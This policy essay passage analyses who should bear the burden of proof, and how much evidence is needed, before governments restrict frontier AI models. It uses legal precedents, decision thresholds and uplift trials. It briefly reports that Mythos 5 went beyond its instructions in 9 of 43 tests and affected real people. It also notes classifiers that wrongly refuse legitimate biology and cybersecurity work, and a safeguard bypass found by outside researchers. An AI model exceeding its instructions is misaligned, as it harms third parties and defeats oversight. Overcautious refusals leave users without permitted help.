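Counting training operations avoids a long argument about test results, but it is a crude guide to danger, since a model above the threshold can be poor at hacking and a smaller one can be good at it. That matters less because the classification does not take a model off the market. The provider has to assess and reduce the risks, and can demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice or by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In the pumping-station case, such a presumption would make the developer keep working on its monitoring while the model stayed on sale. A law that banned every model above 10^25 operations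 unless its developer could rebut the presumption would need a much more accurate trigger.

### The burden moves between the parties

American employment law has a version of this rule. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a worker without direct proof of discrimination can begin by showing, for example, that she was qualified and that the employer rejected her but kept looking for applicants. The employer must then give a lawful reason for rejecting her, and the worker must show that this reason is a pretext. The worker has the burden of persuasion throughout, but because the burden of production shifts to the employer, she no longer has to guess what its explanation will be.

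For AI models, the nearest equivalent is the EU procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence would be enough if nobody answered it. In proceedings that could end in a fine, the provider then has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, though its model may already be unavailable. A source at Anthropic said that in June the company had 90 minutes to take its models down.

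In the pumping-station case, the two-day break-in would be enough to require the developer to respond. The developer might produce records showing that it usually closes attackers' accounts within hours. The agency would then have to explain why a careful attacker could avoid detection for longer. This exchange makes a tie less likely because each side has to disclose what it knows, but the law still needs a default rule for who loses if the official remains undecided, even when the burden shifts.

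### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows none of these four rules. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

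A developer therefore has to show what it does about risk, but not that the risk is low. It can comply by setting itself a lax threshold and meeting it. If the state sues, it has to prove that the developer broke its duties. Neither law lets officials block a release because a model is dangerous. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that later removed that prohibition.

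### The case for putting the burden on developers

Supporters of putting the burden of proof on developers point out that developers hold the model and the test data, and can test versions that nobody outside the company has seen. Developers also profit from a release, while strangers suffer most of the damage if something goes wrong. And if the government has to prove danger, a developer can benefit from not looking for it, because testing could produce evidence that the government would use against the developer.

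The argument from knowledge is strong for claims about capability and safeguards but weaker for claims about harm. Anthropic knows more than any agency about how Fable 5's classifiers work, but the NSA probably knows more about which groups are planning attacks and what they lack. A sensible rule could make the developer prove the claims it can test and the government prove those that depend on government intelligence. The argument from profit is also incomplete because hospitals and utilities that would use a model to repair their software lose out when it is unavailable.

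In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil and colleagues proposed that the regulator list the kinds of harm it cares about and set an acceptable risk for each. The developer would have to show that it stays below those levels. The paper's examples include a 1-in-100,000 risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same figure for cyberattacks. Wasil and colleagues drew on industries such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that damage to the core would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

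Wasil and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence a developer could offer:

- how the model behaves in tests, including attempts to make it misbehave
- what researchers can learn about its internal workings
- how the developer trained it
- how well the company protects its systems, reports problems and prepares for emergencies

A developer would usually present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first two types matter most for misuse. Fable 5's launch depended on outside controls, since Anthropic did not claim that the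 underlying model was weak.

A safety case's stated use matters as much as its argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, when Google used it internally. The argument did not cover customers, who had to develop safety cases for their own products. The paper calls this a "non-trivial exercise" and recommends that developers supply safety evidence their customers can build on. Similarly, a good safety case for Mythos 5 at 100 vetted organisations would prove little about the safety of Fable 5 on public sale.

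A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft with a safety case, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the key dangers. If a developer writes the safety case for its own model, someone independent needs enough time and access to challenge it.

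### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Critics object that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so a law that demanded proof would ban every advanced model. A red team can report that it found no jailbreak, but another team may find one the next day, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. *Affirmative safety* gave the objection some support in 2024 when it acknowledged that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for the most advanced systems were rare.

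Some object that developers cannot prove a model is harmless. The usual reply is that they only need to meet a stated risk level. Reactor designers do not prove that an accident is impossible, and drug makers do not prove that a drug is harmless. Even then, developers still have to measure the risk. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core will fail from long records of valve and pump failures, but developers have few such records for AI-assisted attacks.

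Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts get past a safeguard, testers would need to make about 300,000 attempts without one success. This calculation holds only if real attackers behave like the testers, but a capable attacker would look for a method the testers missed. The 1-in-100,000 figures in *Affirmative safety* are even harder to check because they concern whole catastrophes and don't specify a time period.

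A maximum risk level can amount to a ban if the regulator sets it far below anything a developer can demonstrate, or become meaningless if the regulator accepts any expert's estimate. A more workable rule would require something testers can observe, such as proof that an experienced team failed to break the safeguards within a fixed number of weeks. This would not establish that the model is safe, but both sides would know in advance what evidence is enough.

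### The 2025 debate about waiting for evidence

When a technology is new, whoever bears the burden of proof will often be unable to meet it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 called this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose unnecessary measures, and those that wait may be unprepared when a danger appears.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argued that requiring strong evidence before any regulation leads governments to neglect some risks. They compared this demand to the calls for more research that the tobacco industry made in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry made in the 1980s to delay action. They proposed that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to report on their models and give researchers access to them.

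In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) worried more about acting too strongly on uncertain forecasts. They argued that drastic restrictions could make society worse off if AI develops like earlier technologies, and they preferred policies that help whichever forecast is right. They also wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

The comparison with tobacco seems more persuasive than it is because everyone now knows that cigarettes kill. Warnings that did not come true, such as OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, are easier to forget. Both papers still support rules that produce evidence, and such rules need less justification than a ban. A government should not have to prove that a model is dangerous before it can ask for test results, since those results would show whether it is.

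### "Cannot rule it out"

In 2025 several developers voluntarily took on a form of the developer's burden. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stronger protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic's tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the capability level requiring those protections, but the company could not rule out that further tests would find it. In July OpenAI also applied stricter safeguards as a precaution to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

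Under this rule, a model gets ordinary safeguards only if it is clearly below the threshold. Models that are clearly above it and doubtful cases both get strong safeguards. The developer therefore needs evidence to justify weaker safeguards, and a lack of good tests leads to more protection.

The rule is reasonable largely because a mistake does little harm. If Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, the mistake meant some extra work for Anthropic and some wrongly refused biology questions. A government that used the same wording to withdraw every model whose danger it could not rule out would do far more harm. Almost no advanced model could pass, because testers can rarely rule out a jailbreak that nobody has found yet. The developers' decisions in 2025 are therefore a good precedent for adding safeguards in doubtful cases, but a poor one for recalling a product.

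### When a developer refuses access

None of these rules works well if one side denies the other access to the model. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners. Ross Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, that the company had declined to submit the model to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

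Two weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request offered an explanation for Anthropic's conduct other than that it had something to hide. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", and that the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic declined to comment, but appeared to have complied. In October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

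A refusal is stronger evidence of a fault when developers with nothing to hide rarely refuse. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious undisclosed fault. If 60% of developers with such a fault and 30% of those without one would refuse access, a refusal raises the official's estimate to 33%. If the government has asked everyone to refuse, those figures might be 95% and 90%, and the estimate rises only to about 21%. By late September, Anthropic's refusal was therefore poor evidence about Mythos 5.1. Whatever the reason for it, the refusal left the British government without test results of its own.

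Courts draw a similar distinction. They may assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it, but they first ask whether that party controlled the evidence and whether it had an innocent reason. A regulator can avoid guessing at motives by making access a legal duty. The European Commission can require a provider to give access to a model for evaluation, including its weights (the numbers that training produces) and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. Refusal is itself an offence, so the Commission can fine the provider without deciding what the tests would have found.

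Where access is voluntary, as in Britain, the effect of refusing it depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that has to prove its model is safe will lose if it withholds the evidence, but it may win by withholding it if the government has to prove the model is dangerous.

### When a developer's warnings count against it

A developer that shares its findings may have them used against it. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos became part of the case for restricting its models in June. Lawyers can also use such warnings in claims for damages. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product-liability cases have long admitted a company's safety reports and risk analyses as evidence that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise researchers to test less or to describe their findings more vaguely.

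Anthropic has continued to publish unwelcome findings since June. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) examined tests in which Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 attempts and affected real people and organisations. But the UK institute had already revealed the incident in August, so Anthropic could not have kept it secret. A better test of candour would be whether a developer discloses a serious fault that only it knows about, and outsiders cannot count the faults a company has not disclosed.

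Making developers prove safety creates a different temptation to publish only the good results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials registered with the FDA with what medical journals published about them. Of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive, 37 were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as negative results, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. Turner and colleagues could make this comparison because drug makers had to give the FDA their unfavourable trials too. An AI regulator would need the same right to see every relevant test, including those the developer stopped early.

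Aviation offers one way to protect people who report problems. American pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and regulators can still deal with the danger. A similar rule for AI would spare developers fines for faults they promptly disclosed, but would still let the government restrict a model with a serious fault.

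Officials also have to consider exactly what a warning covers. Anthropic's statements in April were good evidence that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, and a government could fairly rely on them without repeating every test, but they were not evidence that Amazon's technique gave Fable 5's users the same abilities. If officials treat an admission about capability as an admission about safeguards and harm too, developers will have good reason to disclose less in future.

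## How much proof is enough, given the cost of each error

Officials deciding whether to restrict a model could restrict a safe one or leave a dangerous one unrestricted, and how sure they need to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Doctors make similar choices. They often start antibiotics for suspected meningitis before the test results arrive, even when they think the patient probably has something milder, because a few days of unnecessary treatment does far less harm than a missed infection. Before a risky operation, they want to be much surer of the diagnosis.

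### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, which means that all four claims about it (capability, uplift, safeguards and harm) are true. F is the cost of a wrongful restriction, and M is the cost of a wrongful release. An official who restricts the model has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. For an official who leaves it on sale, the expected cost is p × M. Restricting the model does less expected harm when

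p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

In a 1968 article, the law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a juror should convict when the probability of guilt is above 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Replacing Dg with M and Di with F gives the formula above.

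Suppose an official must decide whether to take a new model off the market for 100 days. If the model is safe, withdrawing it will cost its developer, its users and everyone else a total of $0.5 billion. If it is dangerous, leaving it on sale will cause $20 billion of damage. To minimize expected losses, the official should restrict the model if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 0.5 / 20.5, or about 2.4%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold rises to 50%, which is the preponderance standard. Anyone who requires 95% certainty that a model is dangerous is treating a wrongful restriction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful release.

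The threshold can matter more than who bears the burden of proof. A government that bore the burden would usually find a 2.4% standard easy to meet. A case with a 41% chance of being right, for example, would meet it but fail the preponderance test.

### When a test is worth waiting for

Before any testing, the official thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. An available test catches 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would flag 40 of the dangerous models and 190 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has a 40 in 230 chance of being dangerous, or about 17%. It would clear 10 dangerous models and 760 safe ones, so a cleared model has a 10 in 770 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.3%.

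With a threshold of 2.4%, the official would restrict the model without any test, because 5% is above the threshold. Only a negative result would reverse that decision, because 1.3% is below the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the official would leave the model on sale without a test, and neither result would change that.

A test helps with this decision only if some possible result would change it. Under the low threshold, restricting the model without a test has an expected cost of $475 million, which is 95% of $0.5 billion. With the test, there is a 19% chance of wrongly restricting a safe model and a 1% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous one. These errors have a combined expected cost of $295 million, so the test saves $180 million on average.

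The test saves less the longer it takes. If the result takes 40 days, the official can act on it for only the remaining 60, and the test saves $108 million. An official with a low threshold should therefore restrict the model first and test it quickly, while one with a high threshold should leave it on sale during testing.

Better evidence could still change the decision under the 50% threshold. Two positive results would raise the probability to 46%, and a third would raise it to 77%, but only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. A second team that reuses the first team's prompts will mostly repeat its errors. A single positive result would be enough if the test wrongly flagged only 4% of safe models. If the official had started at 10%, a negative result would leave the probability at 2.7%, which is still above the low threshold, so the original test would be useless there too.

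### What a wrongful restriction costs

Lost sales are the easiest part of F to estimate. Anthropic's sales from April to June passed $11.5 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reported that Fable 5 made up 8% of July spending on Anthropic models among businesses that use the payment-card company Ramp. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's customers in June, 18 days offline would have meant about $180 million in lost Fable 5 sales. The estimate is closer to $260 million if it is based on the annual sales rate of $65 billion that Anthropic had reached by July, which Willison took from the Financial Times.

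Either figure could be too high, because Anthropic kept its other models running and some customers presumably switched to them. But lost sales leave out whatever Fable 5 was worth to users beyond its price. Security experts complained that the order had taken a repair tool away from defenders, and a hospital breached through an unrepaired flaw could lose far more than it paid for the model.

Some of the damage can continue after the order is lifted. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the security leaders who asked the government to reverse the order wrote of "market uncertainty". A company whose product depends on a model that could become unavailable in an evening may choose a foreign or open model next time, and investors may demand a higher return for funding American models.

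Rivals can also use the time to catch up. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris argued that losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had inconvenienced Chinese developers but not slowed them, because they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. If she is right, the order did more harm and prevented less than its supporters thought.

### What a wrongful release costs

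A figure of $20 billion for M is large but plausible. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack that spread through companies around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. To include deaths in M, officials have to put a dollar value on them, which many people find distasteful. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so $20 billion is equivalent to about 1,500 deaths.

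M should include only the damage that restricting this model would prevent. If attackers could do three-quarters of the damage with a free model, M falls to $5 billion and the threshold rises to 9%. The standard of proof therefore depends heavily on marginal uplift. Anthropic's claim that eight other models could produce the same exploit demonstration implied that M was close to zero for the jailbreak Amazon had found.

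The threshold also depends on whether anyone can undo the release. Anthropic runs Fable 5 on servers it controls or rents, and shut it off within about five hours of receiving the letter. If officials in the worked example could spot the danger and withdraw the model after ten days, a wrongful release would cost $2 billion instead of $20 billion, and the threshold would be 20%. That assumes the damage shows up quickly, but someone who used a model to design a pathogen might wait a year before releasing it.

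Anyone can download and run a model with open weights, so nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Before the release, the full $20 billion is at stake, and 2.4% is the right threshold. Afterwards, an order might prevent only 1% of the damage because so many people already have copies. That would reduce M to $0.2 billion and raise the threshold to about 71%. Officials who wait for clearer evidence about an open model may therefore get it too late to prevent much of the damage.

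### How long the order lasts

A short restriction doesn't justify weaker evidence if the costs of both errors build up steadily, though governments often defend restrictions as temporary. In the worked example, a wrongful restriction costs $5 million a day and a wrongful release $200 million a day. An 18-day order would risk $90 million to prevent $3.6 billion of damage, and the threshold would still be 2.4%. The number of days cancels out of the formula because shortening the order reduces the harm it might do and the harm it might prevent by the same proportion.

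The first days may be the most dangerous, because attackers could use them to plant hidden access in power grids that would remain after the model was gone. If that adds a one-off loss of $10 billion to M, the threshold for the 18-day order drops to about 0.7%. This is the best argument for acting quickly on weak evidence, but it depends on showing that the first days are the most dangerous.

Disruption can also grow as a restriction continues. Customers who would wait 18 days for a model may sign long contracts with a competitor if the wait lasts 100. If their departure adds $1 billion to F, the threshold for the longer order rises from 2.4% to 7%. If the official put the danger at 5%, a restriction that was reasonable on the first day would then be too costly to keep for the full period, even without new evidence. Officials should therefore have to justify an extension separately.

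### How developers respond to the rule

Kaplan's formula leaves out how other developers respond to the decision. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argued that the strength of evidence a legal system requires should depend partly on how that requirement changes people's behaviour. A weaker requirement makes penalties more likely for wrongdoers and innocent people alike, so it deters more harmful acts but also discourages more harmless ones.

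Some decisions, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug, are mainly about what to allow in future. For these, Kaplow recommended the same comparison of harms and benefits that a doctor makes. An examiner should want more assurance before licensing someone to drive a lorry carrying hazardous chemicals than before licensing an ordinary motorist. But taking away a licence both prevents future harm and penalises past conduct. Kaplow called such cases "mixed", and would add deterrence and chilling to the calculation.

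The June order was mixed in this sense. It prevented people from using two models, and it showed other developers that the same might happen to them. Some will have responded by testing their safeguards harder before a launch, and others may have made their models less useful. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported experts' fears that developers would remove abilities that cyber defenders rely on. After the models returned, Luta Security said that all US developers were under pressure to adopt overly sensitive filters so that the government would not single out their models. Neither source measured the effect, though Fable 5's filters did become stricter.

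Adding chilling to F and deterrence to M roughly accounts for these reactions. If a wrongful restriction makes other developers hold back useful features worth $1.5 billion, F rises to $2 billion and the threshold to about 9%. If restricting a truly dangerous model also makes competitors careful enough to prevent another $20 billion of damage, the threshold falls back to just under 5%. The size of each effect depends on how well developers understand why the government acted. If they don't know what Anthropic did wrong, they can't avoid doing it themselves, and may drop anything that looks risky.

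Another reason Kaplow gave for demanding more proof is that governments can use the law against their opponents. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon in June, and Axios reported that the administration was portraying the security researcher Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat". Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards, so none of this shows that the order was a pretext. But a 2.4% threshold would make it easy for officials to punish a company if they wanted to. Kaplow acknowledged that nobody can reliably tell in advance which cases need the extra protection, and that demanding strong proof in all of them would let some dangerous conduct continue.

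### A tiny chance of a vast loss

The formula gives strange answers when M is enormous. If a wrongful release could kall all 8 billion people alive, and each death counts as $13 million, M is about $100,000 trillion. With F at $0.5 billion, the threshold is roughly one in 200 million. No test could show that the probability of danger is below that, so every advanced model would stay off the market. Philosophers discuss a similar problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets someone to hand over money by describing a threat so terrible that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the cost of paying.

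One reply is that restriction could also lead to vast losses. A restricted model might have helped to stop a pandemic, or found a flaw in a country's power grid before an attacker could use it to shut the grid down. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related objection to the strongest forms of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to prevent any possible serious harm. He argued that regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle would forbid regulating as well as doing nothing. If officials count the possible losses on both sides, the argument no longer automatically favours restriction, but they have to compare two minute probabilities that they have no good way to estimate.

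A more practical answer is to ignore dangers for which nobody has any real evidence. Under more moderate versions of the precautionary principle, a government can act before scientists have established that a risk is real, but it needs some evidence first. EU law also requires this minimum evidence, and EU courts explained the requirement in a case about animal feed.

### The evidence floor in Pfizer Animal Health

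Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists had warned since the 1970s that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass their resistance to humans, leaving some infections untreatable. In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four of these additives, although nobody had proved the link. Pfizer, the only maker of one of them, virginiamycin, sued. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the alarm had started, and had concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban.

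The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the court held that the Council did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or serious, and did not have to wait for more research. But the Council could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or "mere conjecture". It needed as thorough a scientific assessment as possible in the circumstances. It could reject its own committee's advice only by giving specific reasons of at least the same scientific standard as that advice. According to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), officials also could not aim for "zero risk".

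Two features of the case lowered the threshold of proof, as the formula predicts. The court called antibiotic resistance "virtually irreversible", and the Council had presented the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. The ban's interim status justifies a lower threshold less than it seems to, because the ban had already lasted almost four years by the time of the judgment.

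The judges gave less attention to F. In 1999 the court's president refused to suspend the ban while the case continued, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance*, 1999). Taken literally, that means F is zero whenever health is at stake, so any risk above the floor would justify a ban. The 2002 judgment did consider whether the ban was disproportionate. F would be harder to ignore for an AI model that hospitals use to protect themselves, because a ban could also endanger health.

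The same court was stricter two months later, when it annulled the Commission's withdrawal of several anti-obesity drugs. It held that the Commission had exceeded its powers and that a change in expert consensus about whether the drugs worked was not enough to justify withdrawing them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases*).

Under a similar rule in the United States, Amazon's report would probably have met the minimum standard of evidence, since its researchers had a working technique. The government would have had more trouble meeting the duty to assess the risk and give reasons, because Lutnick's letter did not explain what was wrong with the safeguards. The minimum standard rules out conjecture but doesn't settle how much more evidence officials need, so they would also have to compare the harm from each kind of error.

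### When the numbers are disputed

Nobody knows F or M to within a few per cent, and each side has reasons to prefer its own figures. Three years after Kaplan's article, the law professor Laurence Tribe concluded in *Trial by Mathematics* that lawyers had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials. Tribe worried that things people can easily count would crowd out things they can't. In a dispute about a model, that could mean counting lost sales but overlooking lost trust, which has no dollar figure.

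Officials who refuse to write down numbers still have to decide which mistake would be worse. They can make that judgement visible by giving ranges instead of exact figures. If everyone in the worked example agrees that F is between $0.25 billion and $1 billion, and M between $5 billion and $40 billion, the threshold for restricting the model could be anywhere from 0.6% to 16.7%. A positive test result puts the probability of danger at 17.4%, just above the whole range, so the official can restrict the model without deciding whose estimates are right. A negative result puts it at 1.3%, which is inside the range, so the two sides should then argue about the costs rather than the test.

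The starting estimate of 5% is just as open to challenge. At 2%, a positive result would raise the probability to only 7.5%, and the official would again have to decide how harmful each kind of error would be. Kaplow argued that decisions about future conduct should take account of such base rates, since it would be unimaginable for a doctor to ignore how common a disease is. But doctors have records of thousands of earlier patients, while only a handful of models have been as capable as Mythos 5, and experts disagree about how dangerous those were. An official should at least publish the starting estimate and say how far the decision depends on it.

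### Measures short of withdrawal

Kaplan's juror can only convict or acquit. MIT OpenCourseWare lists this as an objection to the approach, because a court cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the chance of guilt. Regulators have more options, such as limiting a model to vetted users or requiring stricter filters, a staged release or closer monitoring of accounts by the developer.

Suppose the worked example includes one such option, stricter filters that would cost users $0.1 billion if the model is safe and prevent 80% of the damage if it is dangerous. The official should now allow unrestricted sale if the probability of danger is below about 0.6%, require the filters from there to about 9%, and withdraw the model only above that. At the starting estimate of 5%, the model stays on sale with filters. A negative test result lowers the estimate to 1.3%, which is still above 0.6%,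 so the filters stay in place. A positive result leads to withdrawal. Only the positive result therefore changes the decision, whereas only the negative one did when the choice was between sale and withdrawal.

A measure can be harsher in practice than on paper. The June order covered only foreign nationals but ended up shutting out everyone. Officials who want a partial restriction need to ask whether the developer can carry it out.

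Filters also hinder legitimate work for as long as they are in place. Anthropic built a "safety margin" into Fable 5's classifiers, so they catch many harmless requests. Months after the model's return, Anthropic was still telling customers to expect frequent switches to weaker models during routine cybersecurity work. It also advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research, because the classifiers caught a large share of questions about drug design and toxicology. Luta Security pointed out that most organisations that need help with their defences will never qualify for Mythos 5. A government that counts only withdrawals as restrictions will overlook these effects.

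The scale that Anthropic and other companies began drafting in June could help officials choose between measures. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The first score roughly measures marginal uplift, and the others affect how much damage is likely and how soon. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak. It has not proposed a score at which a government should withdraw a model, and a company would have an interest in setting that score high.

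### Compensation for the people who pay

Adding up the costs hides who bears them. Developers and their customers bear most of F, while most of M falls on third parties, such as patients in a hospital that attackers have shut down. If a developer would lose $0.25 billion in sales from a withdrawal and expects to pay $1 billion in damages after a wrongful release, its private threshold is 20%. An official whom voters would blame for an attack but not for lost sales has a threshold close to zero. So the two could agree on every test result and still sincerely disagree about what to do.

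Compensation would bring them closer together. If the government had to pay for wrongful restrictions, it would have to take F into account, and developers would lose less by reporting faults. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it orders them to destroy because of avian flu, partly so that they report sick flocks promptly. It can refuse to pay farms that neglect its biosecurity rules. A similar scheme for AI could exclude developers who had ignored a known fault.

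US courts already use a version of this between private parties. Someone who wins a preliminary injunction in federal court normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrongful, though the federal government is exempt.

It is hard to decide which restrictions count as wrongful. With a 2.4% threshold, an official who acts on a 5% risk will restrict 19 safe models for every dangerous one, and each decision will have been right. If developers must show that the official was unreasonable to receive compensation, almost none of those 19 would get anything. Paying whenever later testing shows that the model was safe would be fairer, since the public benefits from the caution. Officials might then hesitate to restrict a dangerous model if the money came from their own agency's budget, so a separate fund would work better. Lost sales are only part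 of F, and a payment to Anthropic would not help a hospital that had gone without the model. For Fable 5, compensating the company for 18 days of lost sales would have cost roughly $180 million to $260 million, minus whatever its customers spent on other Anthropic models during that time.

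## Uplift trials

The damage a restriction would prevent depends on uplift, and the most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment with people. Researchers give two groups the same task, let only one group use a model, and compare the results. RAND and OpenAI each published an early trial of this kind on biological threats in January 2024. Researchers have since run larger trials, and some of the results seem to contradict each other.

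### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a real laboratory, which Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial followed the usual steps.

Researchers begin by recruiting people with a stated level of skill. Active Site recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. If participants had picked their own group, the keener or more able ones might have chosen AI, and researchers could not have separated the effect of motivation or ability from the effect of the models.

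Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they set a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. Active Site set five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

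Graders should not know which participants had the model. Two coordinators who did no grading collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, but the analysts still did not know who had used AI, so they could not have picked a mark to favour either group. The participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

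Finally, researchers compare the two groups' success rates and calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance. Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Without that commitment, a team can measure many outcomes and report only the one that supports the conclusion it wants.

### Choices that decide the answer

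Two careful teams could follow these steps with the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because several decisions are left to them.

The results of an uplift trial depend partly on whom it recruits. A novice has more to learn from a model, but an expert asks better questions and notices more of its mistakes. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise. A trial with undergraduates is therefore a poor guide to what a trained microbiologist could do with the model's help.

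A trial measures what AI adds in total if its control group has only the internet, and marginal uplift if the group has an older or rival model. Keeping a control group away from AI is getting harder, since search engines now put AI answers above their results. Active Site blocked these answers, but four of its 76 internet-only participants still reported occasionally using AI to study. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Interviewees described this problem and others, such as models changing partway through a study.

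Researchers also have to decide whether to test models with their safeguards on. Active Site used models without safety classifiers, so its trial provides evidence about the capability and uplift claims but not the safeguards claim.

A trial's results also depend on how much time and training participants get. Some trials last two days, while a real attacker might work for a year. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Anthropic has sometimes paired biologists with specialists in using language models instead. This comes closer to measuring the most a model can do, though most attackers would have no such partner.

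The most useful trial for the dispute over Fable 5 would have compared people using the model with Amazon's bypass against people using GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody has published such a trial.

### Novices in a laboratory

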